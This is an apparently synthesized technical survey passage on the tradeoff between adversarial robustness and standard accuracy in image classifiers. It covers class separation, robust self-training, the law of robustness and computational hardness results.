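The two papers on Gaussian clouds use $\ell_2$ adversaries, and the choice of norm matters. In Dan and colleagues' 50-dimensional example, the clouds were round, but the best robust classifier against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary still differed from the best standard classifier.

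Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks, with classes they had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. The theorem does not apply to these models because they had limited data and a different kind of attention, so their lost accuracy need not come from a conflict in the data.

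## The view that the accuracy loss comes from finite data and training methods

Every conflict between robustness and accuracy proved so far involves classes that overlap or touch, or noisy labels. If the classes lie further apart than an adversary can reach, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The standard accuracy that networks lose under adversarial training must then have another cause. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in four image datasets and concluded that current training methods cause the loss. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed how a small sample can cause the loss even when a perfect robust predictor exists.

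### How far apart the classes lie

A distribution is r-separated if different classes are at least $2r$ apart. An adversary who can move each input by less than $r$ then cannot make inputs from two classes coincide. To test whether images have this property, Yang and colleagues searched for the nearest training image with a different label, separately for every training image and every test image. They used the $\ell_\infty$ distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet, the last dataset in the table, contains larger photographs in nine broad classes.

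| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels therefore differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness levels in at least one pixel value. An adversary with a budget of 8 levels could move both images toward each other and still leave a difference of at least 38. The training set is r-separated with $r=0.106$, more than three times the attack radius.

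Yang and colleagues left out three SVHN images and a handful from Restricted ImageNet. One SVHN image appears twice, labeled as a 1 and as a 5, and three Restricted ImageNet photographs appear under both the cat and dog labels. These duplicates would make the smallest distance between differently labeled images zero, but they are too few to affect accuracy noticeably.

### A classifier built from distances

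Suppose the whole distribution is r-separated and has two classes. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the sets of all inputs that can occur in each class, and let $\mathrm{dist}(x,X^+)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of $X^+$. Yang and colleagues define the score

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X^-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,X^+)}{2r}$$

and predict its sign. A positive input has distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the other, so its score is at least 1. By the same argument, a negative input has a score of at most $-1$. Moving an input by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so a move of less than $r$ changes the score by less than 1 and cannot change its sign. The classifier therefore has zero standard error and zero robust error. With more than two classes, it picks the class at the smallest distance. If the separation measured on CIFAR-10 held for all such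 photographs, an attacked image would lie at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not contradict this result, because the classes in its setting overlap. The strong feature has the wrong sign for some inputs and the weak features are Gaussian, so either class can produce almost any combination of values, and no $r>0$ separates the classes. The theorem's limit on robust accuracy also requires an adversary who can move each weak feature by at least the distance between the class means, whereas the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the measured distances between classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff in image classification is not intrinsic.

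### Separation in a sample and in a distribution

The proof requires the classes to be separated across the whole distribution, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. In high dimensions, classes can look well separated in a sample even when they overlap heavily in the distribution.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy and robustness conflict even though a large sample can be well separated. With the earlier numbers, the model has 10,000 weak features and an attack radius of 0.06, and no classifier has robust accuracy above 95%. A sample of 25,000 examples from each class contains 625 million pairs from different classes. Within a pair, the difference in each weak feature is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2$. The two examples lie within 4 of each other only if all 10,000 differences are below 4, which has a probability of about $4\times10^{-21}$.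 Every pair is therefore almost certainly more than 4 apart, which is over 60 times the attack radius. This sample would count as extremely well separated by the measurements in the table.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can differ from its distribution. They argue that close pairs of images, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should be possible. This is true in the sense that some classifier achieves it, but a classifier can also be perfectly robust on all 50,000 examples from the Tsipras model, and only by memorizing them.

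Other evidence suggests that photographs differ from Gaussian noise. When Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random, differently labeled images were closer together than with the true labels, so pixel distance carries some information about the class. Raghunathan and colleagues also note that people still recognize photographs that an adversary has slightly altered.

Even if the distribution is separated, a learner may not be able to find the robust classifier, because it has only a sample, whereas the score above uses every input that could occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that learning a robust linear classifier can require a number of examples proportional to the dimension, even when the data are separated. When Yang and colleagues included the test images in the training set, networks of standard design reached robust accuracies of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99%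 on CIFAR-10. Networks of this size can therefore represent a robust classifier for all the images in a dataset, but the experiment doesn't show whether training could find one that works on new images.

### Accurate on training images, less accurate on new ones

Yang and colleagues next trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 by several methods and tested each trained version with a ten-step PGD attack at radius 0.031. For TRADES, a higher weight again penalizes changes in the output under attack more strongly. Each row describes a single training run.

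| Training method | Standard accuracy, training images | Standard accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% | 49.9 points |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 48.6% | 42.7 points |
| TRADES, weight 6, with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 26.5 points |

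Adversarial training produced a network that was almost perfectly accurate on its training images and 93% accurate when those images were attacked. The loss of accuracy appeared only on new images. This fits the view that the problem lies in generalization, but it does not rule out a conflict in the data, because a network that memorizes its training set would show the same pattern if the classes overlapped.

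Yang and colleagues also measured how fast the network's outputs can change near a test image. The average rate was 426 for the ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES at weight 6. The classifier in their proof changes slowly near the data, and so did the most robust networks. But slow change alone did not ensure high accuracy. A method that penalizes steep gradients lowered the rate to 29, close to the rate after adversarial training, but reached only 80.7% standard and 21.3% robust accuracy.

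Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, is a common way to improve generalization. Yang and colleagues found that dropout cut the robust generalization gap of TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 16 points, mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell from 91.2% to 78.8%. Robust test accuracy rose by 3.7 points and standard test accuracy by only 0.2, so the network remained about 9 points less accurate on ordinary images than one with ordinary training.

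Dropout helped more on SVHN. With TRADES at weight 3, it raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, while an ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% standard accuracy. On MNIST, the larger of two networks lost no standard accuracy, with 99.6% under TRADES at weight 6 and 99.5% under ordinary training. The measured separation between classes does not explain these differences. At the same attack radius, CIFAR-10's classes are more than twice as far apart as SVHN's, yet the loss of standard accuracy is larger on CIFAR-10.

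### How correct extra examples can raise the error

Raghunathan and colleagues show that adversarial training can make a model less accurate even though the examples it adds to the training set are correctly labeled. Their setting is linear regression with $y=x\cdot\theta^*$, with no noise, no overlap and no restriction that excludes the right answer. No permitted perturbation changes $y$, so the true coefficients $\theta^*$ have zero standard error and zero robust error. Both errors here are expected squared errors.

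There are fewer examples than coefficients, so many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the learner picks the shortest one. The following example has the same structure as theirs, but with numbers chosen for convenience.

Let $\theta^*=(1,0,1)$. The three features of an input are independent and normal with mean zero and variances 1, 10 and 1. The adversary may add or subtract $\delta=(1,1,-1)$, which leaves $y$ unchanged because $\delta\cdot\theta^*=1+0-1=0$. The learner has one training example, $x=(0,0,1)$ with $y=1$.

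The shortest vector that fits this example is $(0,0,1)$. It gives the first feature zero weight, so its error on a fresh input is $x_1$ and its standard error is 1. The adversary can shift the prediction by 1 in either direction, which raises the expected squared error to about 3.60.

Now add both perturbed copies of the training example, $(1,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,2)$, each with the correct value $y=1$. To fit them, the first two coefficients must sum to 1. The shortest solution is $(0.5,0.5,1)$. The adversary can no longer change the prediction, so the robust error falls to the level of the standard error. But the first two coefficients are each wrong by 0.5, and the standard error is

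$$0.5^2\times1+0.5^2\times10=2.75 .$$

The perturbed copies improved robustness but nearly tripled the standard error. They determined only the sum of two coefficients, and the learner divided that sum equally because this gives the shortest coefficient vector. The second coefficient should have stayed at zero, and an error in it adds a lot to the standard error because the second feature varies so much.

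Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the general case. Let $v$ be the part of $\theta^*$ that the added examples reveal, $w$ the part that remains unknown, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the inputs. Adding the examples reduces the standard error by

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v .$$

The first term, the benefit of the new information, is never negative. The second can be negative when fitting $v$ causes larger errors in directions that matter more. In the example, $v=(0.5,0.5,0)$ and $w=(0.5,-0.5,0)$. The terms are $2.75$ and $-4.5$, so the standard error rises by 1.75.

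If all features had the same variance, the second term would be zero and the added examples could only help. In the example, they would reduce the standard error from 1 to 0.5. With enough data, the examples determine every coefficient, so $w=0$, the second term is again zero, and the harm disappears. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less as the number of labeled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, most clearly on MNIST, so the effect of more data may depend on the dataset and the range of sample sizes.

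A second illustration fits a smooth curve to a few training points on a staircase, which is the true function. The ordinary fit is nearly a straight line and has a small error because it follows the staircase's overall rise. Adding perturbed copies of the points forces the curve to be flat around each one. The smoothest curve that meets this condition fits the steps near the points but misses the overall rise elsewhere. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that standard error can increase greatly only if the true function is considerably more complex than the ordinary fit, as the staircase is.

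These results apply to linear models that minimize a fixed norm. The mechanism they establish could also operate in deep networks, but it is harder to describe which of the many functions that fit the training data a deep network will learn.

### Robust self-training

In the regression example, the learner erred because it did not account for the second feature varying more than the first. It could have learned this from unlabeled inputs. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019 to improve robustness, uses such inputs. It first trains an ordinary model on the labeled data and uses that model to label many unlabeled inputs. It then trains a second model on both sets, with a loss that rewards agreement with the labels on unaltered inputs and stable predictions under attack.

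For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues analyze a strict version that considers only coefficient vectors that fit the labeled data and give the same prediction under every permitted perturbation. Among these, it chooses the one whose predictions on unlabeled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example, the first two coefficients $a$ and $b$ must sum to 1, and minimizing $a^2+10b^2$ gives $a=10/11$ and $b=1/11$.

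| Learner | Coefficients | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| With perturbed copies | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that with unlimited unlabeled inputs, this learner's standard error never exceeds the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its standard error. In their proof, a vector's standard error is its squared distance from $\theta^*$, with each direction weighted by its variance. The vectors that meet the two conditions form a flat set that contains $\theta^*$. Robust self-training moves the ordinary solution to the nearest point of this set, which cannot increase its distance to any point in the set, including $\theta^*$.

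They then tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images, a radius of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

| Training method | Unlabeled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
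| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy. Combined with adversarial training, it reduced the loss of standard accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4. The loss is 4.6 points when measured against ordinary self-training, a fairer comparison because it used the same unlabeled images. The guarantee for linear regression therefore does not fully hold for neural networks, and Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether more unlabeled data would eliminate the remaining loss.

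The unlabeled images seem essential. When Yang and colleagues tried the same kind of loss with only labeled images, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.9% to 85.1%, depending on the weight, and robust accuracy was 39.6% to 41.8%. Plain adversarial training was about as accurate on ordinary images and more robust.

The loss also depends on the perturbation set. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, using the worst of ten random transformations of each image. Standard accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised these to 95.8% and 75.1%.

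### How far a robust boundary has to move

Yang and colleagues' theorem does not cover classes that meet. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two such classes in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, comparing the boundary of the best standard classifier with that of the most robust one. They allow boundaries of any shape, and their main theorem assumes unlimited data. Within any bounded region, the two classifiers' positive regions lie within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of each other if the standard boundary is smooth, and of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. An earlier bound, of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, was almost useless in high dimensions.

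The argument for smooth boundaries starts from a balance condition. If the robust boundary moves slightly outward, the adversary can push some more negative inputs across it, those at distance $\varepsilon$ outside, but can no longer do so for some positive inputs at distance $\varepsilon$ inside. At the best position, these two amounts are equal, apart from a correction for curvature. Since the class densities change little over a distance of $\varepsilon$, the two classes must be almost equally common at the robust boundary. Morris and colleagues assume that the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the standard boundary, so the robust boundary must lie close to the standard one.

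Their theorem limits only the distance between the boundaries, but the increase in standard error is even smaller than that distance. Both classes are about equally likely near the standard boundary, so changing the prediction there adds few errors. The extra standard error therefore grows roughly with the square of the distance, and is of order $\varepsilon^2$ for a smooth boundary.

The earlier example of two Gaussian clouds with 20% positive inputs shows this scaling. The best standard threshold is 0.693. The best robust threshold is 0.730 against an adversary with radius 0.05 and 0.770 against one with radius 0.1. These shifts raise the standard error by only 0.01 and 0.05 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points at radius 0.5.

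The theorem may give no useful limit for photographs at the usual attack radius. In the smooth case, its constant grows in proportion to the dimension $d$. With $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the product $\varepsilon d$ is about 96, but two images can differ by at most 1 in any pixel value. The version for finite data also requires at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples, which is $10^{15}$ for ten dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

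### Newer training methods and the remaining loss

If training methods cause part of the loss, better methods should reduce it. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack at one tenth of the usual strength. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitable weak attack improved its standard accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

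Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker perturbations for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. An extra loss term trains the network to make its output on this blend match the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies. This should make the network's outputs change gradually as the input changes.

Wang and colleagues tested RAAT with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and averaged three runs. On ResNet-18, a small network, RAAT had 83.7% standard and 47.9% robust accuracy, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for adversarial training. On a larger network, both methods had 87.5% standard accuracy, and RAAT raised robust accuracy from 51.0% to 51.8%. These gains are small compared with the remaining loss, since *VanillaBench* reports 93.0% standard accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18.

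Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, also attribute the loss to the training objective. They found that after adversarial training, successful attacks changed a network's outputs less than unsuccessful ones. They infer that training suppresses output changes too strongly on difficult images and leaves the boundary in the wrong place. The same result would appear if these images lay close to the boundary, where a small change can flip the answer. Their method trains the outputs to change in proportion to the perturbation. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, this method reached 82.3% standard and 50.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a version of RAAT built on another recent method reached 82.8% and 51.7%.

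Progress is easier to see over a longer period. *VanillaBench* compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, published from 2018 to 2024, with ordinary ones. The robust models' average standard accuracy rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary model stayed at 99.5%. On average, the 98 robust models scored 12.0 points below that model and 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The shortfall against the best ordinary model was 5.9 points for the ten most robust models, and the smallest for any model was 4.3 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

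For models with an exact architectural match, the accuracy loss averages 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. The two datasets have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 divides them among 100 classes, leaving 500 per class instead of 5,000. A shortage of data would produce the larger loss on CIFAR-100, but so could classes that are harder to tell apart.

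## The view that the cost lies in model size and computation

A learner can fail to produce a robust classifier even when one exists and the training data are enough to identify it. The classifier may be too complex for a model of ordinary size to represent, or finding it may take too much computation to be feasible. Worst-case bounds on the number of examples don't account for model size or computation, even though the learners that achieve these bounds can need exponentially many runs of robust empirical risk minimization (RERM).

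### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the distance its input moves. If a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ outputs $+1$ at a training image, its output stays positive until the image has moved by at least $1/L$. A small constant therefore guarantees robustness around every training example that the function fits.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot have a small constant if they fit noisy data closely. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with inputs in $d$ dimensions, scaled to a typical length of 1, and labels between $-1$ and $1$. The labels are noisy, so even the best possible prediction has an average squared error of $\sigma^2>0$. If a model with $p$ parameters has a squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\kappa$ on the training set,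 then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ C\,\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

for some constant $C$, up to logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels at all, as with $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, or $d$ times as many.

CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images and $d=3{,}072$ input dimensions, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for several model sizes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column shows how far an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.5 would move the output at that slope. Scaling each image to length 1 reduces this perturbation to about 0.018.

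| Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 12 | 0.22 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| 154 million | 1 | 0.02 |

A change of 1 is enough to take an output of $+1$ down to the decision boundary.

### Why a small class of smooth functions cannot fit noise

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions: a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Formally, every $L$-Lipschitz function $f$ must satisfy

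$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for some constant $c$. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The argument is simplest when fair coin tosses decide the labels. Fix a function $f$ before drawing the data, and suppose its average output is zero or less. To output $+1$ at some input, $f$ must exceed its average by at least 1, which happens with probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$. About half the labels are $+1$, so the probability that $f$ fits all of them is at most about

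$$\big(2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}\big)^{n/2}.$$

If the average output is positive, the same argument applies to the labels of $-1$. A class of $N$ such functions is therefore unlikely to contain one that fits unless $\ln N$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$. A model with $p$ parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32p}$ functions, so $p$ must also be at least of order $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the square root in the theorem.

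For CIFAR-sized data with $c=1$ and $L=1$, this calculation gives a minimum of 1.73 million parameters. Without the smoothness condition, a fixed function matches the coin tosses with probability $2^{-n}$, and the minimum is only 1,563. These figures are well below $nd$ and $n$, respectively, because a single parameter can store 32 bits. The first is about 1,100 times the second, and this ratio grows in proportion to $d$.

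Real-valued parameters have infinitely many settings, so Bubeck and Sellke replace them with a fine grid. This requires limits on the size of the parameters and on how fast the output changes as they vary. For labels that are only partly random, they show that if a model's training error is below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. A smooth function varies too little to correlate with the noise on most samples.

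The theorem depends on label noise. Without it, the correct function could be smooth and simple enough for a small model to represent. The theorem also does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

### How tight the law is

Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are also enough to fit the data smoothly. Their construction puts a smooth bump of height $y_i$ around each training input $x_i$. Random inputs in high dimensions lie far apart, so the bumps do not interfere. Specifying the centres and heights takes $n(d+1)$ numbers. Projecting the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions first gives smaller, steeper models that match the rest of the tradeoff curve between size and smoothness.

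Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, can improve the tradeoff by only a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. Peter (*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, 2026) proved the same rate for some distributions with heavier tails and for data whose successive examples depend on each other. Peter also cites a July 2026 proof by Shmalo that covers two-layer networks with weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor.

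However, a large model is not necessarily smooth. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network. These models remained sensitive to perturbations at every size. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote among many models might be another way to supply the extra capacity, though they do not prove an equivalence.

### From training images to new ones

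The law relates training error to the function's steepest slope anywhere, and neither quantity determines robust test accuracy. The bump construction, for example, fits the training set smoothly with about $nd$ parameters. But a fresh input is typically too far from every training input to lie under a bump, so the function outputs zero there and is useless for prediction.

Conversely, a large Lipschitz constant does not prove that an adversary will succeed on fresh inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its squared slope, averaged over inputs, is exponentially small. Fresh inputs then almost never fall in the steep regions. Peter describes a classification result by von Berg and colleagues that relates more closely to robust accuracy because it bounds the average distance to the decision boundary. For classifiers that fit every training label, this distance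 is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt d)$, where $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class.

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the law and robust generalization an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a partial result for squared error. An adversary with an $\ell_2$ radius of $\rho$ can change the output of an $L$-Lipschitz function by at most $L\rho$. If the training error is at most $\sigma^2-\kappa$, the training error under attack is therefore at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\kappa}+L\rho)^2$. On fresh data the error cannot fall below $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. The robust generalization gap, measured here in squared error, is thus at least

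$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\kappa}+L\rho\big)^2 .$$

For $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\kappa=0.09$, $\rho=0.05$ and $L=1$, the gap is at least 0.0475. The same formula gives 0.09 with no adversary, so it describes ordinary overfitting to noise rather than a difficulty specific to robust learning.

Next, More and colleagues derive lower bounds on $L$. The bound over all Lipschitz functions is of order $n^{1/d}$. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) had found the same rate without an adversary, for any distribution on a bounded region, in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For CIFAR-sized data, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the bound hardly restricts $L$.

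The second bound depends on $\rho$ and covers functions whose robust loss on fresh data is small. With the numbers above and unlimited data, it tends to $L\ge2$. But setting $\rho=0$ in the same inequality gives a stronger bound for the same functions, so the dependence on $\rho$ comes from the method of proof. The bound also requires $\kappa$ to exceed a constant times $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-sized data, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996 and $\kappa$ cannot exceed 1, so the condition fails unless that constant is unusually small.

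More and colleagues prove that a sufficiently smooth model that fits noise has a robust generalization gap. They do not prove that a larger model would have better robust test accuracy, because neither bound includes the number of parameters, and they report no experiments.

### The dimension of real images

Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the relevant $d$ may be much smaller than the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller "effective dimension" in place of $d$, and they prove it for some curved surfaces. They cite estimates of the effective dimension of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. If CIFAR-10 also had an effective dimension of 40, $nd$ would fall from 154 million to 2 million.

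Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% near 200,000 parameters and reached 95% near 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. This is closer to the experimental results than the rule of one parameter per example, but they call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured robust test accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the theorem concerns training error and $\ell_2$ distance.

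For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundredth of the 200,000 values in an image and predict that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks in 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion, so size alone might have explained their weakness. However, the estimate of 40 dimensions gives a requirement of only 560 million parameters, which the larger of those networks already had. Bubeck and Sellke expect a higher requirement because tightly bunched data behave as if they had more dimensions. If the inputs lay on a sphere of radius 0.1 instead of 1, the effective dimension would rise from 40 to 4,000 and the requirement to 56 billion parameters. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the effective dimension, which nobody has measured reliably. Experiments on how robust accuracy scales with computation, described later, test the role of size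 more directly.

### Networks of exponential size

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied robust test error for well-separated classes and ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. To classify $N$ training examples robustly, a network needs at most about $Nd$ parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. To classify new inputs robustly, the number it needs can grow exponentially with $d$, even if a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly.

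For example, suppose the first $d$ coordinates of an input are a corner of a cube, so each is 0 or 1, and each of the $2^d$ corners has an arbitrary positive or negative label. One more coordinate equals $+s$ for positive inputs and $-s$ for negative ones, where $s$ is tiny. A linear classifier that uses only this coordinate classifies every unaltered input correctly.

An adversary who can move each coordinate by $s$ can set the last one to zero, so a robust classifier must determine the label from the corner alone. Such a classifier exists because the corners are far apart compared with $s$, but it has to store an arbitrary table of $2^d$ labels. For $d=40$, this takes at least 34 billion 32-bit parameters.

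Li and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound that holds for arbitrarily small perturbations and for any type of model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. They conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new images because the models have limited expressive power, not because the algorithms are flawed.

However, the bound applies to the hardest arrangement of the classes. If a corner's label depended only on its first coordinate, a tiny network would be enough. When the labels are arbitrary, a learner can only guess the labels of corners missing from its training data, so it would need examples of most of the $2^d$ corners as well as a large network.

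Low-dimensional structure weakens this bound too. Li and colleagues prove that if the inputs lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, a network of size exponential in $k$ is enough, and that in the worst case this growth is unavoidable. If each dimension doubled the required size, 10 dimensions would multiply it by about 1,000, 40 dimensions by about $10^{12}$, and 3,072 dimensions by a number with 925 digits. A robust network can therefore be a practical size only if $k$ is small or the classes have a simple shape.

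### A task that takes few examples but too much time

Even if a small robust classifier exists, finding it may be infeasible. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) list four possible reasons why known methods fail: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argue against the data explanation and show that the computational one is possible.

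Their argument about data works by elimination. Suppose the learner knows that one of $2^{1000}$ candidate classifiers is perfectly robust. A candidate with robust error above 1% survives $m$ examples with probability at most $0.99^m$, so about 69,000 examples are enough to eliminate every such candidate with 99% confidence. But no computer could check $2^{1000}$ candidates one by one.

To show that there may be no shortcut, they hide the difference between the classes in a few directions of a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The simplest version uses one hidden direction. A class 0 input's coordinate along it is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A class 1 input's coordinate is 0 with probability $2/3$ and $+\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with probability $1/6$ each. Both distributions have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, as does a standard normal distribution. In every other direction,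 the inputs are Gaussian for both classes. Anyone who knows the hidden direction can tell the classes apart, even after small perturbations, because their values along it are at least $\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$ apart. But the classes have the same averages, variances and correlations, so these statistics don't help someone who doesn't know the direction.

The full construction blurs the values slightly and matches many more moments, which brings the two sets of values closer together. It uses several hidden directions at once to restore the distance between the classes. The number of nearly perpendicular sets of directions is exponential in a power of $d$, but on the order of $d$ examples are enough to identify the right one. Bubeck and colleagues then add a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. This makes standard learning trivial, but an adversary with a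 radius larger than $\rho$ can erase the extra coordinate, so a robust learner has to find the hidden directions.

They prove that this takes exponentially many steps in the statistical query model. An algorithm in this model uses queries instead of individual examples. Each query returns the average of a chosen function over the distribution, with a small error, and gives information about only a tiny fraction of the possible hidden directions. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, all fit the model.

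This theorem does not depend on any unproven assumption, so no new algorithm can refute it. However, an algorithm outside the query model might still solve the task. In 2018, the only problems known to be hard for query algorithms but easy for others involved systems of linear equations over finite fields, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly. Bubeck and colleagues also left open whether natural data are ever hard in this way. Photographs are at least easier than the constructed task, since adversarial training reaches substantial robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while no feasible query algorithm does much better than chance on the constructed task under attack.

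### The cryptographic version and its assumption

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction to statistical queries by making a cryptographic assumption. The two classes are random bit strings and strings that a generator computes from a short random seed and a large number $N$, the product of two secret primes. Generated strings are so rare that, with 1,000-bit seeds and 10,000-bit strings, for example, nearly every random string differs from all of them in more than 3,000 places. An adversary who flips fewer than 1,500 bits can therefore make the classes overlap on only a negligible share of inputs, so a very robust classifier exists.

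Anyone who knows the two primes can recognize the generated strings efficiently. In principle, identifying the primes takes a number of examples proportional to their length in bits. But if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, no feasible algorithm can do much better than chance on every such task. As before, an extra coordinate that reveals the label makes the standard version easy without making the robust version any easier.

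Quadratic residuosity is the problem of deciding whether a number is the remainder when some perfect square is divided by $N$. For $N=21$, 1, 4 and 16 are such remainders, while 5, 17 and 20 are not. This is easy to check using $21=3\times7$. For example, 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and no perfect square does. The assumption is that the problem is infeasible for large $N$ without knowing its factors, so a fast factoring algorithm would refute it.

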